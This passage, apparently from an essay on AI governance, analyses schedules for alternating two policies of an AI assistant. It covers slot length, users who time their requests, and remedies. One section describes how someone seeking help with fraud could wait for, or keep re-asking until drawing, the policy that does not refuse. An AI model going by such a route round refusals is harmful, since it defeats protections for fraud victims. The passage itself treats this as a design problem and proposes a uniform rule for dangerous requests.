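If the backlog halves every week and a handover can multiply it by eight, each slot must last at least three weeks to keep the backlog from growing. With four-week slots, the backlog at worst halves from one slot to the next. With two-week slots, it could double each time and be 32 times as large after five slots.

Some slots can be shorter than the minimum. Control theorists have shown that an occasional quick switch is safe if handovers are rare enough on average, so the parties can allow for emergencies without giving up the guarantee. But the result applies only if each policy, run alone, brings the system back to normal, and the designer has to estimate λ and μ. Estimating them is feasible for a backlog of cases but much harder for something like public trust in a chatbot, where a dwell-time calculation would look more precise than it is.

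A minimum slot length also gives the auditor more time to identify each policy and leaves the monitor fewer switches to supervise. But longer slots increase the lag, so the dwell time should set the lower limit on slot length, and the parties' willingness to wait should set the upper limit.

### Users who time their requests

A published timetable lets people plan. A school can prepare its teachers before the tutoring policy changes, and a firm can finish a project under the policy it started with. But it also lets people wait for the policy that suits them, much as users can escape a population split by pretending to be in another region.

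Suppose policy B runs for 40 per cent of the months and policy A for the rest. Requests would arrive evenly through the year, except that 20 per cent come from people who want B and can wait for it. B then handles 52 per cent of requests, made up of its usual 40 per cent and the 12 per cent that would otherwise have arrived in A's months.

For dangerous requests the problem is more serious. If A refuses to help with a certain kind of fraud and B doesn't, a patient criminal can wait for B, so A's months give little protection. A fresh draw for every request would be no better, because the criminal could keep asking. With a 40 per cent chance of getting B each time, the chance of getting B at least once in five attempts is 92 per cent.

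The parties have several possible remedies.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One common rule for the behavior in question | Waiting gains nothing | The parties must agree on a rule and can't take turns over it |
| Longer slots | Fewer people can afford to wait | Parties fall further behind their shares |
| Each case keeps the policy in force when it began | People can't switch in the middle of a case | Both policies run side by side for a while, and people may delay opening a case |
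| Count requests instead of months | B loses later slots if it has served too many people | The dates of future slots become uncertain |
| Keep the order of slots secret | People can't tell when to come back | Nobody can plan, and someone may leak the order |

An order can be secret and still be auditable. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes how airport officials could choose whom to search. In the morning, they pick a secret number and publish a commitment to it. They then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number, and the sum determines whether they search each traveler. Travelers can't predict the sum because they don't know the secret number, and officials can't rig it because they fixed that number before rolling the dice. At the end of the day, the officials reveal the number so that everyone can check the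 selections.

The parties could use such a sum to pick one of the ten possible orders of three A slots and two B slots for each cycle. Each would keep its exact share, but the largest lag could reach 1.2 slots, compared with 0.4 for A B A B A. The order would also not be fully secret, because anyone who has seen the first four slots of a cycle knows the fifth, and users can find out which policy is running by trying it once a slot begins. The method is therefore most useful when people have to commit in advance, for example by booking an appointment.

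Often the parties don't need to stop users from choosing when to make their requests. If a student saves an essay for the month when the assistant has the tutoring style she prefers, she gains and probably nobody else loses. Timing matters when a policy is meant to restrain the person making the request, or when a party cares how many requests each policy handles. The best remedy for dangerous requests is a rule that is the same under every policy. In other cases, it is usually enough to keep a running count of the requests each policy handles.
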